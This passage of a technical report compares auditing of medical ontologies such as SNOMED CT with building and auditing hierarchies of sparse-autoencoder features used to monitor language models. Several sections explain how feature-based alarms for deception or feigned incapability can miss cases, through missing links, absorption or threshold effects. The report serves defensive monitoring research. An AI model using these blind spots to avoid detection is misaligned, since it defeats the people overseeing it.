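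Defects can also interact. The 2023 edition made toxic encephalopathy (brain dysfunction caused by a poison) a kind of toxic metabolic encephalopathy. According to the experts, toxic metabolic encephalopathy should instead be a kind of toxic encephalopathy. Hao and colleagues calculate that a search for toxic encephalopathy therefore found only 67,908 of 192,904 patients, a recall of 35%. But most of the other patients were counted only because a second wrong link put metabolic encephalopathy under toxic metabolic encephalopathy. Without that link, toxic metabolic encephalopathy would cover 68,056 patients, including all 67,908 with toxic encephalopathy, and the recall would be 99.8%. If a curator put toxic metabolic encephalopathy under toxic encephalopathy but left the second wrong link in place, the search would also return nearly 125,000 patients with no recorded toxic cause.

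Hao and colleagues found statistically significant losses of recall and precision, both for the expert-confirmed defects and 800 randomly chosen links used to simulate defects. These tests show little about the size of the problem, because a missing link can never raise recall and a wrong one can never raise precision. The researchers also tested only searches for single concepts, and the figures would differ for patients with other illnesses. The examples are still good evidence that one bad link can ruin a search, and that counting bad links is a poor way to measure their harm.

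### Links between features

Features have no formal definitions, so researchers usually look for links between features in their activations. If feature B is nearly always active when feature A is, B may be a more general concept that includes A.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list what such a hierarchy should satisfy. The most important requirement for searching and monitoring is *activation implication*, which means that whenever a child feature is active, its parent should be active too:

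$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}) = \frac{\text{number of inputs that activate both}}{\text{number of inputs that activate the child}}$$

If a tennis racket feature activates on 1,000 images and the tennis feature activates on 900 of those, the score is 0.9. Grandien and colleagues also allow links from a topic to its more specific aspects, so tennis can link to tennis racket even though a racket isn't a kind of tennis. This makes their hierarchies looser than SNOMED CT's.

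Their other requirements concern what the features mean and how strongly they activate. Here *a_p* and *a_c* are the activation strengths of the parent and the child:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature is interpretable | Average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to strong activations |
| The parent is more general | Whether the parent's images are less similar to one another than the child's |
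| Children of one parent are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| The parent is at least as strong | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid \text{both active})$ |
| The parent often appears in a specific form | $P(\text{at least one child active} \mid \text{parent active})$ |
| Parent and children rise together | Rank correlation of *a_p* with the largest *a_c*, when at least one child is active |

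The last measure detects soft absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. A monitor that raises an alarm only above a threshold could then miss the clearest examples of a concept.

Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features. Two were *Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. One of these has to reconstruct the input with its first few features alone, then with larger and larger sets, which encourages the early features to stay general. The other nests the number of active features instead. The researchers used 500,000 images to build a hierarchy for each SAE and another 500,000 to test it. For five of the six types they linked two features if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, giving stronger activations more weight. The sixth, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built into its design.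 These are the results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text:

| SAE | Training method | Features in the hierarchy | Below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the strongest 64 features | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Penalises groups of features by different amounts | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | Reconstructs with larger and larger sets of features | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Reconstructs with more and more active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
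| H-SAE | Gives each of 361 parents 16 children | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | Adds one feature at a time to explain what is left | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had only two real levels. Even the ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible groups from about a third of its features, but its parent and child features were inconsistent in strength, and parents were often active without any of their children. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity did best overall. It grouped kinds of birds together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also put angels among the birds, presumably because of their wings. It placed swimming pools and billiards under a common "pool" feature; CLIP learned from captions, where the two share that word.

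H-SAE's hierarchy was perfectly regular because its parents and children were active together by design, but many of the children had no recognisable meaning. MP-SAE had no pairs that met the 90% rule. When Grandien and colleagues linked its features by a looser rule, parents were active only 12% of the time that their children were.

All these tests used images. The model closest to a chatbot was Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts pictures, and the researchers studied only its activity on pictures without text. The pattern was similar across all three models, so the problems probably come more from SAE training than from any one model. But results from a few thousand features for photographs are weak evidence about millions of features for language.

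A more basic problem is that the 90% rule makes activation implication look good by keeping low-scoring pairs out of the hierarchy. The excluded pairs include those with the most absorption, where a user most needs a link, since a link adds little when the parent is active anyway. SNOMED CT avoids this problem because its curators can link osteoarthritis to arthritis even if no doctor ever records both codes for the same patient.

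### Evidence from language models

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds hierarchies from text by training SAEs of four sizes together, from 2,048 to 16,384 features. Most features in each larger SAE get a parent in the next smaller one. A training term pushes each parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the combined contribution of its children. Training also sometimes substitutes the children for the parent, so that the two become interchangeable. The method assigns no parent to the 20% of features that least resemble any possible parent.

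For comparison, the researchers trained SAEs of the same sizes separately and linked their features afterwards. The table shows how often the parent was active when its child was:

| Model and layer | Trained together | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

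Training the levels together helped in every case, and at the largest size it also cut the score on a standard absorption test from 15.6% to 7.8%. Some of the resulting hierarchies look very natural. One feature for time divides into daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch divides again into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day. But in Gemma's middle layer, parent features were still inactive almost a quarter of the time that their children were active, and in Qwen this rose to about two-thirds. Luo and colleagues aren't sure whether their method causes this or some of the model's activity isn't hierarchical.

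They also tested whether a parent is active exactly when at least one of its children is. On Gemma's middle layer, disagreements between this rule and the parents' actual activity fell from 36.1 to 21.3. If the rule held perfectly, a monitor on the parent would cover everything below it.

However, features that activate together may have nothing else in common. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a GPT-2 feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was always weakly active on those words, so the pair passed the usual test. Another feature was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as the parent of many narrow features. Such parent-child links are the feature equivalent of wrong is-a links.

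Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a simple classifier to find the direction *d\** that best identifies the child's concept, and then compare it with the directions of the child, *d_c*, and the parent, *d_p*:

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both features point towards the child's concept. The party names failed this test as children of the time feature, while two narrower time features passed. Similarity of direction isn't enough by itself either, so a link has to pass both tests. A feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the concept of Monday better than the time feature did, although Monday is not a kind of prefix.

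Their own SAE enforces the first condition by letting a child activate only when its parent does. It found more pairs that passed both tests than earlier designs did, though some of its links still failed and it had more dead features. The rule guarantees a perfect implication score, but enforcing it this way could be dangerous for monitoring, because if a parent fails to activate when it should, the SAE also switches off every feature below it.

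False parents may be very common. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined thousands of pairs in which one feature's activations appeared to contain another's. It counted a pair as taxonomic if the two features shared at least half of their eight strongest tokens. In a core group of 916 links, 99.6% failed this test, as did 95.2% of 3,409 others. The test is strict because a general feature's eight strongest tokens may leave out most of its legitimate children. But a closer look at one feature also suggested that many parents are false. The feature responded to connectives that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite", and only three of the features nested under it were real specialisations.

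Matryoshka training reduces some of these problems. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found less absorption and splitting in Matryoshka SAEs than in other designs on Gemma 2 2B. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run. An overseer who retrained the SAE might have to rebuild the hierarchy too.

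### Supplying the hierarchy in advance

If an overseer already knows which concepts matter, the SAE can learn a human-written hierarchy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TaxoSAE* with a small taxonomy of animals and another of biographical facts. They stacked three SAEs on GPT-2, one for each level of the taxonomy, and reserved a feature for every concept.

The training questions had labels only for the most specific concepts, such as "cow". To train the level above, the method adds up the probabilities of each parent's children and picks the parent with the highest total. If the bottom level gives cow 0.6, antelope 0.2 and honeybee 0.2, mammal gets 0.8 and insect gets 0.2, so the next SAE learns to activate "mammal".

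The hierarchy carried over to some concepts that the SAEs hadn't seen. SAEs trained with honeybees but not beetles still activated the insect feature on questions about beetles. On unseen concepts, the method identified the right parent up to 37.9 percentage points more often than the alternatives did. Suppressing a concept cut the accuracy of answers about it to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other concepts stayed between 91% and 100%.

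An overseer could try the same approach with a taxonomy of deception. If it worked, a new kind of lie might activate the general deception feature even if it had no feature of its own. But the researchers' two taxonomies each had only 18 concepts at the bottom level, no concept could have more than one parent, and GPT-2 had first been trained on all the facts and links involved. Somebody also has to write the taxonomy, so the method suits monitoring for known dangers better than searching for unknown ones.

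### An alarm for a feature and everything below it

Hao and colleagues' recall formula applies directly to an alarm that goes off when a chosen feature, or any feature below it, is active. *N(c)* becomes the set of responses that set off the alarm, instead of a set of patients.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a deception feature is active in 2,000 out of a million responses and has no features linked below it. Another feature, for pretending to be less capable, is active in 1,500 responses and ought to be linked but isn't. Let *q* be the share of those 1,500 in which the deception feature is active as well, which is Grandien and colleagues' implication score. The alarm misses the rest, so

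$$\text{recall} = \frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 1{,}500\,(1 - q)}$$

| *q* | Responses missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 150 | 93% |
| 0.77 | 345 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 975 | 67% |
| 0 | 1,500 | 57% |

The middle rows use Luo and colleagues' averages for Gemma and Qwen. A program that links only features scoring at least 0.9 would repair the first row, where the missing link does the least damage, but not the other three. If Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are right that general features recover in large enough SAEs, *q* should eventually rise and the links will matter less.

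This recall counts only what the two features detect, so even at 100% the alarm would miss any deception that activates neither. It also gives every response equal weight. If the unlinked feature were active in 30 responses and the deception feature in none of those, recall would still be 98.5%, but the 30 could include the only serious attempts to deceive an overseer.

Now suppose that someone wrongly links a feature for con artists in novels, and this triggers alerts on 18,000 more responses, all harmless. If all the original alerts were justified, precision falls to 2,000 out of 20,000, or 10%. Reviewers would soon see many alerts on fiction and could remove the link. A missing link produces no alerts, so someone has to look for it.

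## How auditors find errors in ontologies, and how many they find

An ontology can pass its classifier's checks and still be wrong, because a concept can lack a link or duplicate another concept without contradicting anything. In *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, Wei and Bodenreider (2010) worked out why the classifier had missed two errors that reviewers found among SNOMED CT's concepts for specimens, the samples that doctors send to a laboratory.

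One error was a missing link. "Specimen obtained by amputation" should have been a kind of "surgical excision sample", because an amputation is a kind of excision. Both concepts had complete definitions, which named the procedure that produced the specimen. But SNOMED CT listed amputation and excision both under "surgical removal", with no link between them, so the classifier could not link the specimens. Wei and Bodenreider made amputation a kind of excision in their own copy and reran the classifier, which took about 17 minutes and linked the specimens automatically.

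The other error was a duplicate. "Leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample" mean the same thing, but SNOMED CT listed the first as a kind of the second. The classifier reports two concepts as equivalent only if their definitions match and are complete. Curators had marked "leukocyte specimen" as primitive, which means that its definition is incomplete and the concept could be more specific than the definition states. Once the researchers marked it as defined, the classifier reported the duplicate.

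The classifier also misses some contradictions. Nothing can be both a procedure and a body part, but SNOMED CT's simple logic could not express that two categories exclude each other, so the classifier would not have flagged a concept placed under both.

Before each release, SNOMED CT's owner fixes the contradictions that the classifier can detect. Most errors that reach users are ones that a person has to recognise. Nobody can closely read hundreds of thousands of entries, so auditors use programs to choose which ones to read.

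### Comparing similar names

Concepts with similar names should usually have similar definitions. Agrawal used a program based on this idea to audit the 57,805 procedures in the January 2018 edition of SNOMED CT. The program splits each name and synonym into words, drops minor words such as "the", and keeps only names with at least five words left. It then groups concepts whose names differ by a single word, ignoring word order. A group is a candidate for human review if its concepts have different numbers of parents, attributes or sets of attributes.

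One group contained the first and second stages of an operation to repair an omphalocele, a birth defect of the abdominal wall. SNOMED CT classified the first stage under "first stage of staged operation" but did not classify the second under "subsequent stage of staged operation", although the ontology contained that concept.

The program formed 13,202 groups, and in 73% of them the concepts differed in structure. An auditor checked a random 50 of these, all with four concepts or fewer, and found inconsistencies in 29 groups, affecting 42 of the 146 concepts (29%). The method cannot assess the 64% of procedures that have no similarly named partner. It would also miss a mistake shared by every concept in a group.

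Names can also suggest specific missing links. Hao, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2022), in *A substring replacement approach for identifying missing IS-A relations in SNOMED CT*, looked for concepts whose names contain a parent's name, and replaced that part with a more general concept's name. For example, "open fracture of lateral malleolus" contains the name of its parent, "fracture of lateral malleolus", which SNOMED CT placed under "fracture of ankle". (The lateral malleolus is the bony bump on the outside of the ankle.) Swapping in the more general name gives "open fracture of ankle". SNOMED CT already contained that concept but did not link the open malleolus fracture to it, so the program suggested the link.

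### Looking for irregular shapes

Another method examines the is-a links themselves. In a well-formed hierarchy, two concepts that share ancestors should have only one closest common ancestor, meaning one with no other common ancestor below it. This is because the properties the two concepts share should together define a single category, the most specific one that includes both. Mathematicians call a hierarchy with this property a *lattice*. If two concepts have more than one closest common ancestor, a link or concept is probably missing nearby.

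*Mining non-lattice subgraphs for detecting missing hierarchical relations and concepts* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the September 2015 US edition of SNOMED CT. "Irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhea" and "irritable bowel syndrome variant of childhood" both had two parents, "irritable bowel syndrome" and "disorder of colon". Neither parent was below the other, so the first two concepts had two closest common ancestors. Irritable bowel syndrome is a disorder of the colon, so the hierarchy was missing a link between the parents. Adding it leaves "irritable bowel syndrome" as the only closest common ancestor.

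Finding every such irregularity in the July 2009 edition took nearly three months on a desktop computer, though a later program running on 30 machines could do it in under three hours. In the 2015 edition, Cui and colleagues found 171,011 irregular groups of concepts, called *non-lattice subgraphs*, the largest with 5,137 concepts.

To narrow these down and work out what was wrong, the researchers compared the words in the concepts' names. The two variants of irritable bowel syndrome share exactly the words "irritable bowel syndrome", which is also the name of one of their ancestors. This suggests that this ancestor belongs below the other one. A different pattern indicates a missing concept. SNOMED CT had primary and secondary cancers of the right upper lobe below both "malignant neoplasm of upper lobe of lung" and "neoplasm of right upper lobe of lung", but it had no general concept for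 a cancer of the right upper lobe.

Four patterns of this kind matched 6,801 groups. The researchers randomly sampled 100 of the 1,300 smallest groups among findings and procedures. One researcher then removed 41, including the most complicated cases and those whose fixes SNOMED CT's owner was unlikely to accept. Two experts on the research team found an error in each of the remaining 59, so at least 59% of the original sample had errors. For six of these groups, the experts rejected the suggested fix because the concepts had deeper problems. The other 53 contained 59 missing links and two missing concepts.

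These patterns covered only 4% of the irregular groups. *Auditing SNOMED CT hierarchical relations based on lexical features of concepts* (Cui, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2018) extended the method by giving each concept the words in its ancestors' names as well as its own. For example, "superficial traumatic blister of lower limb" gains the word "injury" from an ancestor's name. It then has every word in "superficial injury of lower limb", so the program suggests that the blister is a kind of superficial injury. The program has to skip names with words like "without", or it would suggest that "periostitis without osteomyelitis" is a kind of osteomyelitis. It produced 41,357 suggestions for the September 2017 edition of SNOMED CT.

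### Grouping concepts by their relations

The method that revealed Wei and Bodenreider's two errors summarises a hierarchy by grouping its concepts according to the types of relation they have. "Surgical excision sample" has one type, which links it to the procedure that produced the specimen. "Abscess swab" also has a relation that specifies the abnormality, so it goes into a different group. The program then divides each group into subgroups, each made up of one concept with no parent in the group and everything below it in the group.

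The group of specimens with only a procedure had four subgroups, headed by "swab", "scrapings", "surgical excision sample" and "specimen obtained by amputation". None of these headings should be a kind of another. With only four headings to compare, a reviewer could easily see that amputation belonged under excision. The duplicate was also easy to spot in the short list of concepts under "white blood cell sample".

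The summary also reveals concepts with unusual definitions. Halper, Perl and colleagues (2017) describe an example from the NCI Thesaurus in *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*. "Transcription initiation" was the only biological process with its particular combination of four relations. The combination was a mistake, and a later release changed it.

Errors tend to be more common in small subgroups. Among SNOMED CT's procedures, reviewers found errors in 15.4% of concepts in small subgroups and 8.8% of those in large ones. Among the NCI Thesaurus's biological processes, the rates were 12.2% for subgroups of up to three concepts and 4.6% for larger ones.

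Concepts that belong to several subgroups are also more likely to have errors, probably because they combine several meanings and are harder to define. Among SNOMED CT's bleeding disorders, the error rate was 26.7% for concepts in two subgroups, 40.8% for those in three, and 64.1% for those in four or more.

The method helps less when most concepts are unusual. The NCI Thesaurus has so many possible relations for tumours that 81% of its 8,166 tumour concepts are in small subgroups, so starting with those hardly shortens a reviewer's list.

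### Measured error rates

One of the highest published error rates is for genes in the NCI Thesaurus. In *Detecting Role Errors in the Gene Hierarchy of the NCI Thesaurus*, Min, Cohen and colleagues (2008) compared the 2004 release with Entrez Gene, a public database, and reported errors in the relations of 1,352 of the 1,786 gene concepts (76%).

Most of these errors were incomplete lists. For example, the entry for the gene IL10RB linked it to communication between cells and to receptor signalling, but not to blood coagulation or the inflammatory response. Lists were incomplete for 1,268 concepts, which were missing more than six items each on average. If incomplete lists didn't count as errors, at most 526 concepts (29%) would have had an error.

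In *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for concepts that were missing relations altogether. They reviewed all 513 biological processes in the NCI Thesaurus that had only is-a links. They also took the eye findings in SNOMED CT that specified only a body site and compared them with other eye findings.

In the Gene Ontology, auditors can check either the terms or the *annotations*, which are claims that a particular gene product has the function a term describes. Like a feature label, an annotation describes something that exists independently of it, and the description can be wrong. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated, without reviewing annotations individually, how many were wrong.

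They matched each gene sequence with a similar one and measured how far the two sequences' annotations agreed. Then they deliberately added errors at known rates and measured how much the agreement fell. For annotations that curators had made without relying on similar sequences, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.758 - 0.706 \times \text{added error rate}$$

With no added errors, the agreement was 0.758. Perfect annotations would agree more often, though not always, because similar sequences can have different functions. Jones and colleagues estimated this ideal agreement in two ways and got 0.851 and 0.882. They then extended the line backwards to find how many errors would account for the difference:

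$$\frac{0.851 - 0.758}{0.706} \approx 13\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.882 - 0.758}{0.706} \approx 18\%$$

The estimated error rate was 49% for annotations that curators had inferred from a similar sequence. Copying a description from a similar sequence seems to have made errors about three times as common. All these estimates depend heavily on the assumed ideal agreement.

The table compares these results with others. Years refer to ontology editions, except in "2017 review", which marks results that Halper and colleagues report without giving an edition.

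| Ontology | Year | Sample | What counted as an error | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT procedures | 2018 | 146 concepts with similar names but different structures | Wrong or missing parents or attributes | 29% | Agrawal |
| SNOMED CT procedures | 2017 review | Small v large subgroups | Any modelling error | 15.4% v 8.8% | Halper and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT specimens | 2004 | Subgroups of up to seven v larger ones | Any modelling error | 10.7% v 6.8% | Halper and colleagues |
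| SNOMED CT specimens | 2009 | Concepts in several subgroups v others | Any modelling error | 55% v 29% | Halper and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT eye findings | 2018 | 96 least-described concepts v 96 others | Missing relation | 44% v 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
| NCI Thesaurus genes | 2004 | All 1,786 concepts | Missing or wrong relation, or incomplete list | 76% | Min and colleagues |
| NCI Thesaurus biological processes | 2017 review | Subgroups of up to three v larger ones | Any modelling error | 12.2% v 4.6% | Halper and colleagues |
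| NCI Thesaurus biological processes | 2015 | All 513 concepts with only is-a links v 100 others | Missing relation | 45% v 13% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology biological processes | 2017 review | Concepts in several subgroups v others | Any modelling error | 30.2% v 21.8% | Halper and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology annotations | 2006 | A database of curated annotations | Wrong or missing term | 28–30% (estimate) | Jones and colleagues |

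### Why there is no overall error rate

Agrawal's 29% comes from a sample drawn only from groups that already looked inconsistent, and most of SNOMED CT's procedures belong to no group. Applying that rate to all procedures would give nearly 17,000 inconsistent concepts, but this is not a reliable estimate. In large subgroups of the same hierarchy, the error rate was 8.8%. Most of the other samples also include concepts that the researchers had reason to suspect.

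The results also depend on how strict the reviewers are. Error rates for SNOMED CT's specimen concepts were 7% to 11% in the 2004 edition and 29% to 55% in the 2009 edition. The concepts probably hadn't become that much worse, because when the same research group repeated its audit of concepts in several subgroups, it found as many erroneous concepts in the 2009 edition as in the 2004 one.

Experts reviewing the same concepts can also disagree. In Zheng and colleagues' study of biological processes, a reviewer with medical training reported that 232 of the 513 concepts were missing relations. The head of the NCI Thesaurus team, who co-wrote the study, agreed about only 99. Counting only those 99 lowers the share of concepts with missing relations from 45% to 19%, not far above the 13% in the comparison sample. A second opinion might have lowered that figure too.

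Some of the rejections were about facts. The reviewer wanted to record that glucocorticoid secretion results in a glucocorticoid, but cells produce the hormone in one process and release it in another. Others were about how to organise the ontology. The reviewer wanted to make defecation part of "gastrointestinal process", but it was already a kind of gastrointestinal process, and the team saw no need for both. The team's head initially accepted only 4 of 113 suggestions for a relation called "part of process", but the study prompted the team to add that relation to 129 of the concepts by June 2020.

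A second opinion can also raise the measured error rate. For the eye findings, an ophthalmologist confirmed all the errors the first reviewer had found and found more.

Few audits grade errors by severity, although some bad links do far more damage than others. One audit of tumour concepts in the NCI Thesaurus did, and counted only moderate and severe errors. It found them in 16% of the concepts that belonged to several subgroups and in 10% of the others. These figures aren't comparable with rates that include trivial mistakes.

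To measure the error rate of a whole ontology, auditors would need a random sample from all of it, a fixed definition of error, and at least two reviewers per concept. About 400 concepts would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, even for an ontology the size of SNOMED CT. The audits in the table were instead designed to find as many errors as possible in limited time, and for that it makes sense to start with suspicious concepts.

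### From suggestion to repair

A program's suggestion becomes a confirmed error only when an expert agrees with it. *Enhancing the Quality of Hierarchic Relations in the National Cancer Institute Thesaurus* applied the search for irregular shapes to a 2019 release and sent a selection of the results to the thesaurus's own curators. They accepted far fewer suggestions than the experts who reviewed similar ones for SNOMED CT:

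| Suggestions | Total | Reviewers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in SNOMED CT, from substituted names | 3,228 | One physician | 89 of 100 |
| Links in SNOMED CT, from irregular shapes and ancestors' names | 41,357 | A terminology expert and a physician | 185 of 223 |
| Links in the NCI Thesaurus, from irregular shapes | 925 | The thesaurus's curators | 50 of 136 (diseases only) |
| Relations for biological processes in the NCI Thesaurus | 232 concepts | The head of the thesaurus team | 99 of 232 |

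This may be because curators know the policies behind entries that look wrong to outsiders, or because the methods suit SNOMED CT better. But SNOMED CT's chief terminologist eventually accepted over 90% of one set of reported errors in its specimen entries.

The 89 confirmed links came from a random sample of the full list of 3,228, so it is reasonable to apply the sample's confirmation rate to the whole list. If the physician's judgement was sound, the list probably contains between 2,600 and 3,000 real missing links. This estimate covers only links that the name-substitution method can find, and nobody knows how many others are missing.

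The researchers also tried to confirm the 3,228 suggestions automatically by looking for the same links in other UMLS vocabularies. These vocabularies contained both concepts for 817 suggestions, but linked them for only 63. Since the physician accepted most of the sample, the other vocabularies are probably missing many of the same links, so the absence of a link there is poor evidence that a suggestion is wrong.

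Many confirmed errors stay in the ontology for years. For their study of patient searches, Hao and colleagues collected 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in six earlier studies of SNOMED CT, covering editions from September 2015 to March 2022. By September 2023, curators had repaired 368 of them, or 45%. They had also removed 19 of the 67 links in the March 2022 edition that a physician had confirmed were wrong.

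Curators fix some errors that auditors never reported to them, so these figures don't show how curators respond to audit reports. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 42 of SNOMED CT's least-described eye findings. By January 2020, two years later, curators had corrected 23 of these findings, although the researchers had never reported the errors.

Some kinds of error get repaired much more often than others. The NCI Thesaurus team redesigned its gene hierarchy in 2006, and Min and colleagues checked which of their corrections appeared in the December 2007 release:

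| Error in the 2004 release | Number | Repaired by December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location on a chromosome | 136 | 117 (86%) |
| No biological process | 61 | 38 (62%) |
| No associated disease | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| No organism | 346 | 55 (16%) |
| Process missing from an incomplete list (sample of 100 genes) | 815 | 8 (1%) |

A gene's location is a single fact that a curator can look up in another database, but completing a list of processes means weighing the published evidence for each one. Min and colleagues suspect that the team applied stricter standards than Entrez Gene did. Difficulty doesn't fully explain what curators left out, because they added few of the missing organisms, even though the answer could be as simple as "human".

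Repairs can also introduce errors. The 2009 audit of SNOMED CT's specimens found as many erroneous concepts as the 2004 audit, but the errors were different. According to Halper and colleagues, curators had accidentally created some while fixing the old ones, and others came with new concepts. In 20 years of auditing research, Halper and colleagues had never seen an ontology become free of errors.

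### Auditing features with these methods

Features have no written definitions, so a classifier has nothing to check. The audit methods in this section mostly need names, links or patterns, some of which have counterparts in a feature inventory.

Comparing names is the easiest auditing method to apply to AI features. A program could find labels that differ by one word, such as "lying to a customer" and "lying to a colleague", and check whether both features link to a general feature for lying. It would probably produce more false alarms than in SNOMED CT, because language models can phrase the same idea in many ways, while SNOMED CT's curators follow naming rules. It would also need to handle features that share a label, such as the 101 that McCann found labeled "plural nouns".

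Searching for irregular shapes is less promising for now, because it assumes that most existing links are right. In the feature hierarchies that researchers have built from activations, many parents seem to be false, and a false parent could cause an irregular shape. Most of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues tested also had only two real levels, which leaves little structure to examine.

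Features lack the formal relations that auditors use to group ontology concepts, but a program could group them by how often they activate, how well their labels score, how reliably they activate on similar text (their sensitivity), and whether they recur across training runs. Features with high label scores but low sensitivity, like the 82 that Tian and colleagues found, would be worth reviewing. It is not known whether small or unusual groups of features contain more errors. Auditors could test this by also reviewing a random sample of ordinary features.

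Activations give feature auditors a test that ontology auditors don't have. If a program suggests that a feature for forgery belongs under one for deception, it can count how often the two activate together across a large body of text. This costs far less than asking a physician, but the result can be ambiguous. The deception feature might not activate on forgery because forgery isn't a kind of deception in the model, or because the forgery feature has absorbed the deception feature in those cases. A person or a language model has to read the text to tell which.

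Auditors can also look for combinations of terms that shouldn't occur. *Term Matrix* describes a quality-control system for the Gene Ontology that examines which terms curators have given to the same genes. Similarly, if a feature labelled "Finnish text" and another labelled "Japanese text" are often active on the same word, at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

Jones and colleagues found a high error rate in copied annotations. The same problem could arise when someone retrains an SAE and gives each new feature the label of the most similar old one. Two features can have similar directions but activate on different texts, so the copied labels would need testing as if they were new.

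Their technique of adding known errors could help estimate how many errors the auditors missed, which none of these audits managed to do. Suppose an auditor secretly replaces 200 correct labels with wrong ones and then runs the usual audit. If the audit catches 120 of the planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 3,000 real ones, the inventory probably had about 5,000 real errors (3,000 ÷ 0.6). This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Wrong labels taken from closely related features would be a fairer test than labels from random features, which would be too easy to spot and would lead the auditor to underestimate how many errors remain.

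## Keeping a vocabulary usable when it changes

Correcting an ontology can cause trouble for people who already rely on it. Patient records contain codes that clinicians chose decades ago, and researchers save searches that depend on particular is-a links. Many of today's rules for changing ontologies go back to Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998), which sets out twelve requirements. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* explains how SNOMED CT meets each one.

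### Permanent codes and permanent meanings

The central rule is that a concept's meaning must never change. Curators can rename a concept if the new name means the same thing. In Cimino's example, they can rename "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when they add "percutaneous pacemaker" to the vocabulary. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because someone who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may have had a different disease. They can't delete the old concept either, since old records still contain it.

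A code should also carry no information about the concept. Suppose a disease has the code 1280 because it belongs under 1200, which belongs under 1000. Curators can't move it elsewhere without changing its code, and each level has room for only ten entries.

Cimino also rejects entries such as "hepatitis, not elsewhere classified". Such an entry covers whatever the rest of the list leaves out, so it narrows each time curators add a specific type of hepatitis, even if nobody edits the entry itself. Absorption can similarly narrow a general feature in an SAE while its label still seems to fit.

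Some coding systems break these rules. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2024) describes 136 vocabularies that an international research network uses to standardise patient data. Three of these, American systems for billed services, drug products and hospital payment groups, sometimes reuse an old code for something new. The network gives each meaning its own identifier and a range of dates, so software needs a record's date to determine which meaning a code had.

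### How an entry retires

When SNOMED CT's editors retire a concept, they mark it inactive, give a reason, and usually add a pointer to one or more current concepts. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* specifies which pointers go with which reasons. The counts below are Lee and colleagues' figures for the December 2025 edition:

| Reason | Pointer | Retired concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | "Same as" one concept | 38,888 |
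| Ambiguous | "Possibly equivalent to" one or more | 32,800 |
| Breaks editorial policy | "Replaced by", "alternative" or none | 15,807 |
| Outdated | "Replaced by", "possibly replaced by" or none | 9,041 |
| Derived from a classification, such as "not otherwise specified" | "Replaced by" or "partially equivalent to" | 9,011 |
| Erroneous | "Replaced by" one concept | 2,545 |
| Meaning unknown | None | 415 |

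Another 22,433 concepts had moved elsewhere, and 12,869 had a reason that editors no longer use, bringing the total to 143,809. Only the pointer for duplicates is meant to lead to a concept with the same meaning, and duplicates make up just 27% of the total.

In a typical case, biologists studied the evolutionary relationships of the bacterium *Klebsiella ornithinolytica* and reclassified it as *Raoultella ornithinolytica*. SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept* tells editors to check first whether two such concepts are duplicates. If only the organism's name had changed, editors would have kept the concept and updated its name. Because its classification had changed, they retired the old concept as outdated, noted the reason, and added a "replaced by" pointer to the new one. The concept for the "ice pick" lobotomy, last performed in 1967, has no pointer because no suitable replacement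 exists.

If editors later retire the replacement, software has to follow a chain of pointers. For example, if they find *Raoultella ornithinolytica* ambiguous and point it to two other concepts, the old *Klebsiella* concept becomes "possibly equivalent to" both under SNOMED International's rules.

A pointer from a retired code to its replacement can be mistaken for a sign that the two are equivalent. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes software that offers users an equivalent concept when they enter a retired code. In one example, it replaces 224799004, "unfamiliar environment" as a type of environment, with 1186687002, "unfamiliar environment" as a clinical finding, which is an observation about a patient. But the pointer between them is "replaced by", which means they are not equivalent, according to SNOMED International's *REPLACED_BY* page.

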